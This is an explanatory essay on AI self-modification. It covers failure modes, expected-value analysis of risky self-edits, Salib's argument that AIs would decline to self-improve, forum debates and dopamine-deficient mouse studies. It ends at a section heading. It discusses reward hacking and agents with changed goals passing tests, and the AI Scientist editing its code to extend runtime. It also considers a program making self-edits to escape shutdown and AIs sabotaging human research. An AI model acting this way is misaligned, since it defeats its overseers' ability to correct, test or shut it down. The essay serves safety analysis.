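# Risky self-edits: how a mind that modifies itself can break, and why occasional successes need not compound

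## What a self-edit is and the ways it can fail

A self-edit is a change that an agent makes to its own code, weights, goals or brain. (Weights are the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts and that determine how the network responds.) Since the 1960s, computer scientists have written about machines that design better machines, usually focusing on recursive self-improvement, in which improvements make an agent better at producing further improvements. A self-edit can also do harm that the agent has trouble noticing, because the edit may damage the abilities the agent needs to detect the mistake.

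Suppose a program writes software about as well as a good engineer and has write access to itself. It can read the scripts that hand it tasks as easily as any other code. It can also open the file that holds its weights, but its engineering skill is little help in understanding several billion numbers. It can change some of them and see what happens. Suppose it does, and the altered version does slightly better on twenty test problems, but the program has no idea why. Should it save the change and carry on as the altered version?

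A mind can be intelligent enough to do engineering and still not understand how it works. Yampolskiy (2015) observes in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that human programmers have access to their own source code, DNA, but do not understand how it produces their intelligence. He adds that a squirrel lacks the mental capacity to understand a squirrel's brain. Getting smarter may not help, since a smarter mind may also be more complicated, and a system that can at first analyse itself completely could lose that ability as it grows.

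### What counts as a self-edit

The program can improve in many ways without changing its mechanism. It can read a manual, practise on old problems or write itself a search tool. Learning French alters a person's synapses, but the brain makes those changes through its usual mechanisms, which stay much the same afterwards. Direct self-modification changes the mechanisms. This distinction is less clear in neural networks, because one set of weights holds both a network's knowledge and its way of reasoning, so a training run meant to add a fact can disturb a skill. An agent that starts such a run on its own weights is making a self-edit, whatever the run was meant to add.

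Yampolskiy points out that more memory or a faster processor improves almost any system without making it better at improving itself. To meet his definition of recursive improvement, the system would have to engineer a faster type of memory rather than buy more of the old type. Some programs constantly rewrite their own code without becoming more capable. A computer virus, for example, may reorder its instructions to evade detection software while its underlying algorithm stays the same.

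Building a successor is closer to a self-edit. But a program that writes a new program is itself unchanged, so it can test the new one, run the two side by side and delete whichever works worse. After a self-edit, no unmodified version remains unless someone has arranged to keep one. The two cases do share a danger. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) argues that an AI able to improve itself has reason, in principle, to fear more capable systems, including those that result from its own self-improvement. He applies the familiar arguments for why people should fear advanced AI to the AI's own position.

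### Four outcomes

An edit that the agent does not fully understand can end in improvement, catatonia, wireheading or goal change. One edit can have several of these outcomes, such as making the agent faster and also changing its goals, but it helps to consider each one separately.

Suppose the program finds that one of its scripts rereads an entire log before every step, and changes the script to read only the new lines. It then gets the same answers in half the time. Few edits are such clear improvements. Yampolskiy holds that no change is strictly an improvement, since a gain in one area comes with a loss in another, and he asks how anyone would compare two versions of a program when one is better at chess and the other at poker. The comparison needs a standard, and the natural one is the set of goals the agent had before the edit, because an edit can also change the goals, as discussed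 later under goal change.

In medicine, catatonia is a condition in which a patient may stop moving, speaking or responding. Applied to software, the word describes an edited agent that stops acting or stops producing usable output, even if the program is still busy. In August 2024 the Tokyo firm Sakana AI announced The AI Scientist, a system that uses language models to attempt research on its own. According to Slashdot's *Research AI Model Unexpectedly Modified Its Own Code To Extend Runtime*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, in one test run the system edited its code to make the script launch itself, which it then did endlessly. People waiting for results notice this kind of failure fairly soon, but the agent can't detect it or try to reverse it if the edit has disabled the part that would have noticed the fault.

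Wireheading means obtaining the reward signal or the measured score directly, without the achievement it was meant to track. The name comes from the idea of stimulating the brain's pleasure centres through a wire. A program might do the equivalent by changing a number in a file. If a timing test measures how well it has sped up a piece of code, it can make the code faster or tamper with the clock. Some cases need no tampering. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* describes agents that repeatedly optimise code and raise an easily computed proxy score while the true objective stays where it was or gets worse. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) argues that, under current training methods, models gain potential control over their reward as they take over their own evaluation.

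Wireheading looks like success to an observer who watches only the score. Detecting it requires a separate measurement, such as a stopwatch that the program cannot tamper with. The agent may know what it has done but has no motive to undo it, because it is doing better than ever by the only measure that now motivates it. An agent can also slip into wireheading gradually. *Technology will destroy human nature* describes a person who finds permanent bliss unappealing but who, on a bad day, edits their brain to feel slightly better all the time. Permanent bliss then seems less objectionable, so they edit a little more.

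Goal change leaves the agent fully competent and points it at something else. Suppose that a research program built to find malaria drugs rewrites the part that ranks its projects, hoping to choose faster, and comes out caring about number theory. It passes every test of ability, perhaps with a higher mark than before. Observers will find out when they look at what it actually works on, and that could take a while if the program has some reason to keep handing in malaria papers. The program itself can read its old instructions and see that it has changed. But restoring the old ranking would now cost it number theory. Judged by the goals it had before the edit, the change is a disaster; judged by the goals it has now, the disaster would be to reverse it. (Formal models of self-editing agents turn largely on which of these two standards the agent applies.)

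So catatonia is the failure that outsiders detect most easily and that the agent can do least about. With wireheading and goal change, the agent may be fully aware of what has happened and choose not to fix it. Both failures can be silent, meaning that the checks in use do not reveal them. Ordinary bugs can be silent too. Yampolskiy compares them to mutations: an error that does no harm at first is very hard to detect, so errors accumulate over generations and build on one another until the software malfunctions, breaks down completely or starts to misjudge the quality of its later versions.

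### Who judges the edit

That last possibility is the worst. The evaluator that decides whether an edit stays may be a proof, a test suite, a person or the agent itself. Suppose the engineer-like program speeds up the module with which it reviews code, and the faster module approves everything. Nothing goes wrong at first, but the next edit will pass even if it is terrible. Yampolskiy credits the researcher Hugo de Garis with the more general point that no higher module evaluates the structures at the top of a self-improving system, so it is hard to see how the system could assess a change to them.

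One could put the evaluator where the program cannot modify it. Yampolskiy asks whether certain parts of a self-improving system, such as its encoded goals and its verification module, must stay the same from generation to generation, much as many related species share stretches of DNA. He leaves the question open. Freezing the evaluator prevents the agent from corrupting it but also from improving it, and the evaluator will eventually have to assess a system more intelligent than itself. In 2015 Yampolskiy counted testing for intelligence above one's own level as an unsolved problem.

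If the evaluator rejects an edit, the edit has to be rolled back. Rollback means restoring the previous version, using something the edit has not damaged. A backup is useless to a catatonic program if that program was the only thing that would have loaded it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999), in *>H: Upgrading*, a mailing-list message about human minds copied into computers, said that to alter his own copied brain he would make backups and "operate on a duplicate rather than myself." The intact original can then inspect the result. It will spot a catatonic duplicate at once, but changed goals are harder to detect, because the original sees only the duplicate's behaviour and test scores, and the duplicate may have a motive to behave well until the inspection is over.

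Rollback also changes which edits are worth trying. Each edit has a break-even probability, the chance of success above which making the edit has a higher expected value than staying unchanged. Dependable rollback lowers that threshold because a failed edit does less lasting harm. Without it, a program that is doing reasonably well needs a much higher chance of success to justify editing its own weights.

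### From the intelligence explosion to seed AI

None of these failures appears in the argument that made self-improving machines famous. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated 1965), the statistician I. J. Good opened by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

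Good's argument starts with a machine far more capable than the engineer-like program. By definition, it outdoes every human designer, so one can hardly object that it might not know what it is doing. It also doesn't have to edit itself, since it can design other machines and stay as it is. But Good gives no reason why each round of design should go as well as the one before. J. Storrs Hall (2007) identifies this gap in *Self-Improving AI*. If people can eventually build an artificial mind equal to their own, that mind could then build another of the same level, but it does not follow that either it or its makers can improve themselves without limit.

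John von Neumann, whom Yampolskiy quotes alongside Good, allowed for failure. He thought that below a certain critical level of complexity, automata that build other automata would degenerate. Above that level, the process could become explosive, with each automaton producing others more complex and capable than itself. The engineer-like program could fall on either side of such a line, and its general competence is a poor guide to which side if what matters is how well it understands itself.

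In the mailing-list message *Re: AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) says that he invented the term "seed AI" and defines it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of the available hardware or becomes clever enough to invent nanotechnology. A program that can rewrite its own code but only partly understands it does not meet the definition. Yudkowsky did not think that a human mind copied into a computer would meet it either, at least at first. He compared reading the brain's low-level algorithms to looking for the spirit of a painting pixel by pixel.

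Yudkowsky's correspondent in the earlier exchange, Billy Brown, wrote that an AI with a rational, readable architecture could improve quickly, while a system without that internal simplicity would have a much flatter curve, "albeit still exponential." Yudkowsky agreed, and added that good documentation would matter too. Both men recognized the difference between readable and unreadable minds, yet they still expected the unreadable ones to compound, only more slowly, and neither gave an argument for why the growth would be exponential.

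*Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, 2022) is a reply from the side of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which grew out of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, to the complaint that MIRI had spent too long on the idea. Around 2003, they say, neither deep learning nor anything else worked well. It was reasonable to guess that progress would require understanding intelligence, and that anyone with that understanding could build a small, clean AI and let it take over the work of improving itself. Instead, the field found fairly brute-force methods that produced a lot of intelligence and little insight into it.

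Soares and Bensinger deny that this refutes the older argument. They say its main conclusion was that a sufficiently smart AI would rapidly leave humans far behind, and that recursive self-improvement was a conservative way to argue for this against people who thought machines would stall near the human level. They allow that the first general AI might have a mind so complex and "kludgy" that it could master nanotechnology before it could master itself. A commenter on the essay objects that this history is too kind, because the Singularity Institute intended to build a seed AI, which made the idea a plan as well as an argument. The commenter seems to be right about the plan, which required a machine that could read its own design. The conclusion can hold without such a machine, because an AI might leave humans behind through better training runs, more hardware or human engineers, with no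 self-edits.

The seed-AI definition excludes an agent that can rewrite itself but cannot predict what the rewriting will do. The claim at issue is that such blind edits mostly fail, and that one which succeeds by luck does not lead to a series of further gains. Growth compounds when each gain makes the next one larger, faster or more likely. If a lucky edit makes the program 5 per cent faster, it will finish its next experiments a little sooner. But the edit comes with no explanation of why it worked, and the next block of weights is as opaque as the last. Yampolskiy describes how real gains can still shrink to nothing. A program that optimises code for speed, applied to its own source code, might gain 20 per cent the first time, 3 per cent the second, and nothing after a few more rounds.

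Evolution produced human intelligence through blind mutation, even though most mutations that have any effect are harmful. The comparison with self-editing is worth taking seriously, but evolution has two safeguards that a self-editing program may lack. First, no mutation can switch off natural selection, since an organism that fails to reproduce leaves no descendants, however its brain rates the result. Second, a population can survive the loss of many mutants, whereas a program that edits its only copy can be destroyed by a single bad edit.

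## One risky edit as a gamble, worked through with numbers

The engineer-like program must decide whether to keep a change to its own weights that it does not understand. The choice depends on how well things will go if it leaves itself alone, how well they would go if the edit worked, and how badly they would go if it failed. With a number for each, we can use expected value to calculate the probability of success at which the edit breaks even. The numbers here are invented. They measure outcomes by the goals the program has before the edit, so wireheading counts as a failure even if the edited version is satisfied.

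### The break-even probability

Let U_stay be the value of staying unchanged, U_success the value if the edit works and U_fail the value if it fails. If the edit works with probability p, then making it has an expected value (the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) of

p × U_success + (1 − p) × U_fail

The program should make the edit if this comes to more than U_stay. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the break-even probability:

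p* = (U_stay − U_fail) / (U_success − U_fail)

The denominator is the difference in value between a successful edit and a failed one, and the numerator is how much the program would lose if the edit failed. A program that is already almost as well off as a successful edit would make it should therefore attempt the edit only if success is nearly certain, while for a program barely better off than a failed version, even a small chance of success is enough to justify the attempt.

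Suppose staying unmodified is worth 10, a successful edit is worth 100, and every failure leaves the program catatonic, which is worth 0. The break-even probability is then 10/100, or 10 per cent, if the program is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about expected value. An edit with a 15 per cent chance of working has an expected value of 15, so such a program should make it, even though it will probably end up catatonic. Many people would refuse a bet like that. They may value carrying on as they are at more than 10, or they may be willing to give up some expected value to avoid the worst result.

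Now suppose the program's owners plan to shut it down but would keep a much better version running, so staying unchanged is worth only 1. The break-even probability falls to 1 per cent because the program has less to lose, even though the edit is no safer than before and the program understands it no better.

A failure can also be worse than catatonia. If a failed edit to the program worth 10 produces a capable agent that works against the old goals, and that outcome is worth −50, the break-even probability becomes (10 + 50)/(100 + 50), or 40 per cent. Many goal changes would be milder. The malaria program that came out caring about number theory is worth roughly nothing to malaria research, much like a catatonic one. The value turns negative when the changed agent competes with the old goals, for example by spending the laboratory's budget and blocking attempts to restore the earlier version.

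The last two cases can occur together. If shutdown threatens the program and a failed edit would work against its goals, the break-even probability is 51/150, or 34 per cent. The threat of shutdown cut the threshold tenfold when the worst outcome was catatonia. Here it lowers the threshold only from 40 to 34 per cent, because a program that expects to be shut down still has reason to avoid leaving behind something that works against its goals.

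Rollback also raises the value of failure in the formula. If restoring the old version loses 1 unit of value, failure is worth 9 instead of 0, and the break-even probability of success drops from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. This applies only if someone notices the failure and is willing to reverse the edit.

The least certain number is the value of success. If it rises from 100 to 10,000, and the failure is catatonia, an edit needs only a one-in-a-thousand chance of success to be worth making. An agent that expects one lucky edit to lead to many more will use a very high number here (whether it should is a question about repeated gambles, discussed later). *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018) describes a possible result, the "optimization trap", in which an agent expects so much from improving itself that it ignores every other activity.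 It never returns to the problem it set out to solve, because it either keeps pursuing unlimited ability or destroys itself.

Turchin also gives a rule close to the formula above, for a risk-neutral AI that wants to take power from humanity. Such an AI will not improve itself extensively if its chance of winning as it is exceeds its chance of winning once improved multiplied by its chance of surviving the process. If those chances of winning are 2 per cent and 50 per cent, the AI should go ahead if it has more than a 4 per cent chance of surviving. The only failure included in the rule is self-destruction. An AI could also survive with different goals and then win power to pursue them, and its earlier self might regard that as worse than losing. Adding that outcome would raise the threshold, as it did above.

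### Testing the edit on a copy

A sensible program would first apply the edit to a copy of itself and give the copy some work to do. Suppose that, before any test, the edit has a 10 per cent chance of being an improvement, a 60 per cent chance of causing catatonia, a 20 per cent chance of causing wireheading and a 10 per cent chance of changing the goals. Let improvement be worth 100, catatonia and wireheading 0, and goal change −50. Without a test, the edit has an expected value of 5, while staying unchanged is worth 10, so the program should not make the edit.

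The chance of passing the test depends on the kind of copy. An improved copy passes 95 per cent of the time, because even a good program sometimes performs poorly. A catatonic copy never passes. A wireheaded copy tries to tamper with its marks, but the original times it independently and catches the tampering in nine cases out of ten, so it passes 10 per cent of the time. A copy with changed goals is as capable as before and may behave well during the test, so it passes 90 per cent of the time.

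| What the edit did | Chance before the test | Chance of passing | Chance of both | Chance after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 10% | 95% | 9.5% | 46% |
| Catatonia | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wireheading | 20% | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| Goal change | 10% | 90% | 9% | 44% |

About one copy in five (20.5 per cent) passes the test, and dividing each entry in the fourth column by that total gives the last column. A pass raises the chance of improvement from 10 to about 46 per cent. It also raises the chance of goal change from 10 to about 44 per cent, because the test removes the visible failures but misses nearly all the hidden ones.

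On these numbers, the test is worth running. Adopting a copy that has passed has an expected value of about 24, compared with 10 for staying unchanged. Running the test, adopting the edit after a pass and staying unchanged otherwise has an expected value of about 13. Nearly all the benefit of testing comes from avoiding catatonia and wireheading. The test hardly protects against goal change, since the program has a 10 per cent chance of ending up with different goals if it adopts the edit untested and a 9 per cent chance if it runs the test first.

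Passing the test also raises the break-even probability of success. Before the test, most failures are harmless by the old goals, so the edit needs about a 15 per cent chance of success to be worth making. After a pass, most of the remaining failures are goal changes, so it needs about 36 per cent. Its chance is then 46 per cent, which is enough, but the margin is smaller than one might expect after a good test result. If goal change were worth −90 instead of −50, the program should refuse the edit even after a pass.

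More testing of the same kind adds little. If the copy passes a second test with the same pass rates, and the two results are independent (a generous assumption), the chance of improvement rises only to 52 per cent, and the chance of goal change also rises, to 47 per cent. A test that copies with changed goals tend to fail would help far more. If only 10 per cent of those copies passed, a single pass would put the chance of improvement at 76 per cent and the chance of goal change at 8 per cent. Such a test would have to reveal what the copy is trying to do, perhaps by observing it when it does not know that anyone is watching.

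Even measuring ability takes more work than the table shows. Turchin reports a chess programmer's estimate that confirming a 1 per cent improvement in a chess program takes more than 10,000 games between the old and new versions, or about a day on a home computer. He gives a possible result of 5,050 wins to 4,950, which would still be weak evidence. If no games were drawn, two equally good programs would produce a result at least that favourable to the new one about one time in six. Chess has clear winners, but on tasks with no agreed score, the original may be unable to tell a small gain from noise.

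An average can also hide a rare failure. Turchin compares an AI that completes ten tasks out of ten with one that attempts slightly harder tasks, completes nine and fails badly at the tenth. Their average performance is the same, but he would put the steady one in a self-driving car and the erratic one in a research laboratory. A self-editing program needs to be steady, like the one in the car, if the tenth task is reviewing its next edit. Establishing that a failure is rare may take thousands or millions of trials.

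Turchin points out that a program can crash if it rewrites the lines it is currently executing, so it has to edit a copy, and then one of the two versions has to be switched off. He calls this the parent and child problem. The child may resist being switched off if the parent dislikes the result, and the parent may refuse to switch itself off even when the child is better. He suggests running the child inside several layers of simulation, so that it cannot be sure which level is real, but thinks this would be computationally difficult. A parent can tell sooner that a more capable child is better, but will also find that child harder to control.

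### Why an AI might decline

An agent that works all this out may decide to stay as it is. Salib argues from three premises that most AIs able to improve themselves would have very good reasons to decide this way. The first is that any level of ability can go with any goal (the orthogonality thesis). The second is that almost any goal gives an agent reason to preserve itself and to acquire power and resources (instrumental convergence). The third is that alignment, making sure that a powerful system shares its maker's goals, is hard. None of these premises depends on the maker being human. Salib allows the reader to take an AI's "fears" as a metaphor, since he needs only that the AI acts as if it had them.

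Unlike human makers, an AI could give its successor an exact copy of its objective function, the formula engineers use to score its behaviour in training. Salib gives two reasons why this is not enough to ensure that the successor serves the AI's goals. If the formula gives an AI credit only for the paper clips that it makes itself, an exact copy is a rival for the same steel. And even if both use a single formula stored in the same place in memory, the AI may not care about the formula, because it may have learned in training to care about something else that went along with a high score.

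Suppose the formula rewards making paper clips, and the AI learns to value bending metal. It retrains itself to score better on the formula and discovers that casting clips is more efficient than bending them. The new version may come to value casting. That is progress by the formula, but the original AI has lost what it cared about. In one experiment that Salib cites, researchers trained an AI to open chests in a setting where keys were always scarcer than chests. When they moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them.

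To protect its actual goals, an AI would first have to locate them among billions of parameters, which neither people nor AIs can do with current methods. The engineer-like program faces the same problem. Salib concludes that an AI should neither build nor become an improved version that would not share its goals.

In his account, whether an AI holds back depends on the order in which it acquires three capabilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning the improved version with its present goals. An AI that learns alignment first can improve itself without pausing, whether or not it ever recognises the danger. If it learns to improve itself first and then recognises the risk, it will improve for a while and stop. If it recognises the risk first, it will wait until it has the other two capabilities.

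Salib expects AIs to be able to recognise the risk of self-improvement before they can improve themselves, and to improve themselves before they can solve alignment. To recognise the risk, an AI only has to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it also needs expertise in machine learning. Alignment is harder still, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable system than to build one that is both capable and aligned. He adds that most people can follow the arguments about AI risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time when AIs reach roughly human ability, provided that the AIs have some influence over it.

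For the kind of edit at issue here, the weak step in Salib's argument is the claim that self-improvement requires everything needed to recognise the risk. A program needs only write access to change some of its weights and see what happens. It need not know any machine learning, or even that it has goals. The claim is plausible for an AI that does competent research on itself. Salib sets aside improvement by fluke because it is less reliable and is not usually what the literature means by "self-improvement". His argument gives an informed agent a reason to refuse an edit it does not understand, but an uninformed agent may never think of it.

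Salib considers whether competition could push AIs to improve themselves against their own judgement, as it seems to push human laboratories. He thinks AIs might cooperate better than people do, because they could show one another their code, or predict one another because they are copies, and at first there would be few of them. They might also sabotage human research, by adding bugs or corrupting data, to prevent people from building a more capable AI that would threaten them too. Showing code works only if the other AI can understand it, which Salib concedes may be a hard problem. Exact copies could predict one another to some degree without understanding the code, and the first AI able to improve itself would have no others to coordinate with. He allows that cooperation could break down as people built more such AIs.

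### Small upgrades and radical ones

Salib first posted his paper in May 2023 and put a shorter version on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss AI safety. Several commenters replied that an AI could improve itself without handing control to an unfamiliar system. It could get faster processors, learn more about the world, build better tools or train narrow systems for particular jobs. A human mind running on a computer might accept more memory, or something like a built-in calculator, but refuse to change its basic ways of thinking. After a few safe upgrades, it might know enough to make a deeper change safely.

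Even simple upgrades can go wrong. Another commenter joked about a new virtual cerebellum with an incompatible device driver, which leaves its owner sitting motionless until the battery runs out. Someone sensibly replied that whoever installed the new driver would put the old one back. Catatonia that an outsider can reverse is about the least harmful failure possible.

Salib accepts that better hardware is a limited and fairly low-risk form of self-improvement, although he notes that an AI might need to build a semiconductor factory to get it, which people would probably notice. He also argues that speed alone could change an agent's priorities. A copy of a human mind that ran very fast would find the physical world painfully slow and would presumably choose to do different things. That may be true, but a processor that is 10 per cent faster seems unlikely to change an agent's values. In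 the forum discussion he conceded that some upgrades are less risky, but said they were also less likely to transform what an AI can do.

Turchin builds a theory on the same division. In his terms, *evolution* is smooth improvement through learning, more computing power, upgraded modules and new subroutines. It mostly affects the outer parts of a system, and the AI can predict the results. *Revolution* is a radical change in the architecture, the goal system or the main principle by which the AI thinks. Revolutions produce most of the gains, he says, but they are intrinsically risky, and the AI has to stop and restart or hand over to a new program. Each revolution opens new possibilities for evolution, so the two can alternate.

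The small changes might be enough on their own. Turchin counts about 30 levels and sublevels at which an AI could improve, from processors to methods of learning. If each gave only a twofold gain and the gains multiplied, the total would be 2 to the power of 30, or more than a billion. He concludes that an AI could become mildly superintelligent without any recursive self-improvement. This total depends on the gains multiplying, and his support for that comes from chess programs, where more processors and faster processors do multiply each other's effect. But those are only two of the roughly 30 levels, and both are hardware. Gains from better learning and better code could easily overlap, because an AI that has already found the efficient method has less to gain from practice. Still, his estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand and the small changes would leave an AI well above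 where it started, without any large gamble.

### Noticing too late

One commenter suggested that an AI could back itself up, change itself a little, check that its values were intact, and revert if they were not. Salib, posting as petersalib, answered that a version with different goals would not want to revert, so the AI would have to foresee the drift just before it happened and stop there. He doubted that it could do so unless it could already read its own parameters well enough to monitor the relevant ones.

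This is a good answer if the edited agent decides whether to restore the backup, but a weaker one if the unedited original or a human engineer decides. Still, either of them has to detect the change first, and in the worked example 90 per cent of copies with changed goals pass the tests. Small steps make detection harder, since each change may be too slight to fail any test. The tester would have to compare the agent with the version from before the first step, not just the latest one.

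Other commenters doubted that an AI's fear of its improved self would do much to protect people, because an AI that can align its successors with itself may still have goals that no human would endorse. An AI with very simple goals might also find it easier to confirm that they had survived an edit, so Salib's barrier would hold back AIs with complicated, human-like values more than others. Another reader disputed this, because simple goals may not make the remaining problems of alignment much simpler. Salib's partial answer is that if aligning a more capable system turned out to be easier than improving one, people would probably solve alignment soon too. But this would not protect people from a particular AI that solved it first.

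### Agents with little to lose

The same untested edit can be a bad bet for one agent and a good one for another. The edit in the example has an expected value of 5, so a program worth 10 as it stands should refuse it. If the owners are about to shut the program down, staying unchanged is worth only 1, and the program should accept the edit, provided that a successful edit would prevent the shutdown. A safe upgrade that makes the program slightly faster would not help, because the owners would shut down the faster version too.

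Commenters on the forum raised this case against Salib. One wrote that a purely selfish agent in their position would experiment on copies of itself and keep them confined, unless it faced a greater danger from others. If the alternative was deletion, or defeat by beings with entirely different values, the commenter argued, a successor that roughly shared its values would be a good bet, even one clever enough to kill it. This argument depends on how closely the successor shares the agent's values. With a 46 per cent chance of improvement and a 44 per cent chance of goal change, the bet is good at the figures used above, but it becomes a bad one if the changed agent would do enough damage.

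Turchin expects the choice to vary with an AI's situation. A mature AI with no rivals can make slow, incremental changes. A young one, still confined by its makers or hiding from them, needs to gain ability quickly and will be more interested in revolutionary changes, and many such AIs will probably fail along the way. He also says that an AI under severe time pressure may postpone revolutionary changes because it cannot prepare and test a new design in time. Urgency can therefore encourage or discourage a risky edit. An AI with a year before its deadline might attempt a carefully tested rewrite, but one with an hour left has to choose between an untested edit and none, and may well choose the edit if it expects to be gone tomorrow.

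There is also a selection effect. If 99 AIs out of 100 decline to build or become something more capable, any improved version will come from the hundredth. That AI may have the most to fear from shutdown, care least about keeping its goals, or have overestimated its chances. General caution would reduce the number of gambles without improving the judgment of the AIs that still take them.

### Would a capable agent be careful by default?

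Everything so far assumes an agent that at least tries to do this calculation. In *Another take on agent foundations*, an online discussion about self-modifying AI, the participants disagree about whether a generally intelligent system would be careful enough without anyone designing it to be. The larger dispute is over whether such a system needs something like formal proof before it changes itself, which a later section covers.

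One participant thinks proof is generally unnecessary, because a bad change to a powerful AI will usually make it perform worse but leave its behaviour broadly the same, so it will still be competent enough to notice the damage and undo it. The participant cites OpenAI Five, a set of programs that learned to play a video game well even though a bug penalised them for reaching level 25. To be extra careful, an AI could modify a copy of itself and test the copy on a suite of problems.

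In the table's terms, this participant thinks the chance of goal change is very low. If we lower it from 10 per cent to 1 and move the difference to catatonia, an edit that passes the same test has about a 77 per cent chance of being an improvement and about a 7 per cent chance of having changed the agent's goals. Much of the disagreement about testing is therefore about how often a careless edit changes an agent's goals rather than its abilities. OpenAI Five is only modest evidence on this, because the programs had one task, people supervised their training, and the bug was in the reward the programmers had written, not in a change the programs had made to themselves.

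A more sceptical participant asks whether the same confidence applies when an AI changes how it evaluates its own edits. The example is Eurisko, a 1980s program that damaged itself until its programmer stepped in. Testing on a copy helps here because the unedited original judges the result. But once the original adopts the edit, the new version judges the next one. To check the copy's judgement beforehand, the test suite would have to include some bad edits for it to reject, and the original might not think of that.

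Correcting a mistake can also do harm. The sceptic imagines a system with two errors that cancel out. It minimises its objective when it should maximise it, but the objective also has the wrong sign, so the system still pursues the right goal. If the agent finds and fixes only one of these errors, it will pursue the opposite of that goal. The optimist replies that performance would collapse at once, and the agent would either restore the old version or find the other error. That seems right for an error this large, but a pair of errors that cancelled only in rare situations would be much harder to find.

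The sceptic and the optimist disagree partly about where self-modification will come from. The sceptic imagines researchers building a procedure that changes the system without much checking, as they already do when they let training adjust its parameters. The sceptic points out that multicellular life depends on mechanisms for dealing with cancers, and that researchers who give self-modification little thought are unlikely to build an equivalent. The optimist does not count ordinary training as self-modification, because the system does not choose when to train or on what data. The optimist is just as pessimistic as the sceptic about a procedure that researchers install, but expects self-modification to arise in a general reasoner that understands how its parts fit together, realises that a change might damage its ability to correct mistakes, and tries the change in a sandbox (an isolated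 environment) first.

The two eventually agree on what divides them. The sceptic believes that reasoning correctly about self-modification may require a complicated theory, and that an AI could become able to modify itself before it realised it needed one. For instance, it might wrongly think that an edit would change its actions but not its values. It would then expect its later self to be disappointed by a bad result and correct it, even though the edit would also remove the disappointment. Or it might keep making changes that each seem worth the risk, under a policy that is likely to end in disaster. The optimist answers that such an AI would be much less intelligent than a person, since a person could do a decent job of modifying humans with a tool they understood reasonably well and a chance to test things first.

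A third participant worries less about goals that shift at random than about "daemons", parts of a system that perform well to gain influence and then use it for their own ends. If daemons can arise, the 90 per cent pass rate for changed goals may be too low, because a daemon would be trying to pass. The optimist accepts that daemons are a reasonable worry, but thinks they need separate research and doubts that stricter reasoning about edits would stop them.

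The optimist also asks whether the sceptic would trust themselves with a tool for modifying their own mind. The sceptic says it would depend on the tool. A dial marked IQ would probably be acceptable, although turning it past the normal human range might cause unexpected harm, such as a higher risk of brain cancer. A set of rules for moving individual cells around would be unacceptable, because nobody could tell what the rules would do. The engineer-like program would be editing a file of several billion weights, which is much more like the cells than the dial. The optimist replies that a sensible person would leave such a tool alone, or do a lot of research before using it, which is good advice for anyone who has the time.

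## Editing a brain: what biology shows about changing one part of a mind

Biologists have changed single parts of animal brains, and injury and surgery have done the same to people. The animals and people did not make these changes themselves, but the cases show what can happen when one part of a working mind changes and the rest stays the same. Two of the failures described earlier, catatonia and wireheading, have close counterparts in living brains.

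### Mice that starve beside their food

Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons use to signal to others, and it plays a part in movement, motivation and reward. In *Dopamine-deficient mice are severely hypoactive, adipsic, and aphagic* (1995), Zhou and Palmiter studied what a brain does without it. They disabled the mouse gene for an enzyme that makes L-DOPA, which neurons turn into dopamine. Other neurons need the same enzyme to make noradrenaline, so they restored the gene in those cells, leaving only the dopamine neurons without it. A few weeks after birth, the mice became inactive and stopped feeding. Their dopamine neurons looked normal and connected to the usual places.

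Within minutes of an injection of L-DOPA, the mice were more active than ordinary mice and ate more. With continued treatment they grew almost normally. *Dopamine Signaling in the Dorsal Striatum Is Essential for Motivated Behaviors* (Palmiter, 2008) reports that each daily dose restores activity and feeding for only about ten hours, and that untreated mice starve by four weeks of age. The injection works like a temporary rollback that someone else has to perform, because a mouse that does not walk to its food cannot medicate itself.

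*Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning* (Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues, 2006) tested whether these mice have a problem with motivation that is separate from their difficulty moving. The mice could choose between two levers, only one of which delivered food. Mice treated with L-DOPA learned to prefer that lever as well as ordinary mice did. Other mice received caffeine, which makes them walk about and eat without restoring their dopamine. Although they had already learned to press levers for food while on L-DOPA, they developed no preference for the lever that delivered food, and they were slower to collect the food they earned.

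The researchers also used a virus to switch the missing gene back on in the dopamine neurons that supply one region, the dorsal striatum. These mice learned the task and would press as many times for a pellet as ordinary mice. Robinson and colleagues conclude that mice without dopamine are less motivated to obtain rewards. Much of the mind is intact in such mice, since they can still learn where food is in a maze and find sweet tastes rewarding.

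The mice are also less inert than the early descriptions suggest, though they still die without outside help. Fujita, Hagino and colleagues (2017), in *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice*, recorded them in their home cages. A day after their last dose, they barely moved while the lights were on but were about as active as ordinary mice in the dark. They have trouble with hard pellets, but they went to a soft gel food about as often as ordinary mice and spent as long at it. They ate less, however. Fujita and colleagues infer that the mice had not lost the motivation to eat, which seems to conflict with Robinson and colleagues' conclusion. Perhaps both are right, since eating gel in one's own cage takes less motivation than learning which lever to press.

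In the same experiments, ordinary mice injected with haloperidol, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, hardly moved for about six hours and ate nothing while the researchers watched. The dopamine-deficient mice kept eating and were more active than the drugged ordinary mice. Fujita and colleagues suggest that other mechanisms partly compensate in a brain that has developed without dopamine. A self-edit to an adult mind is more like the drug, because the rest of the mind has had no time to adjust to the loss.

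### People who act only when prompted

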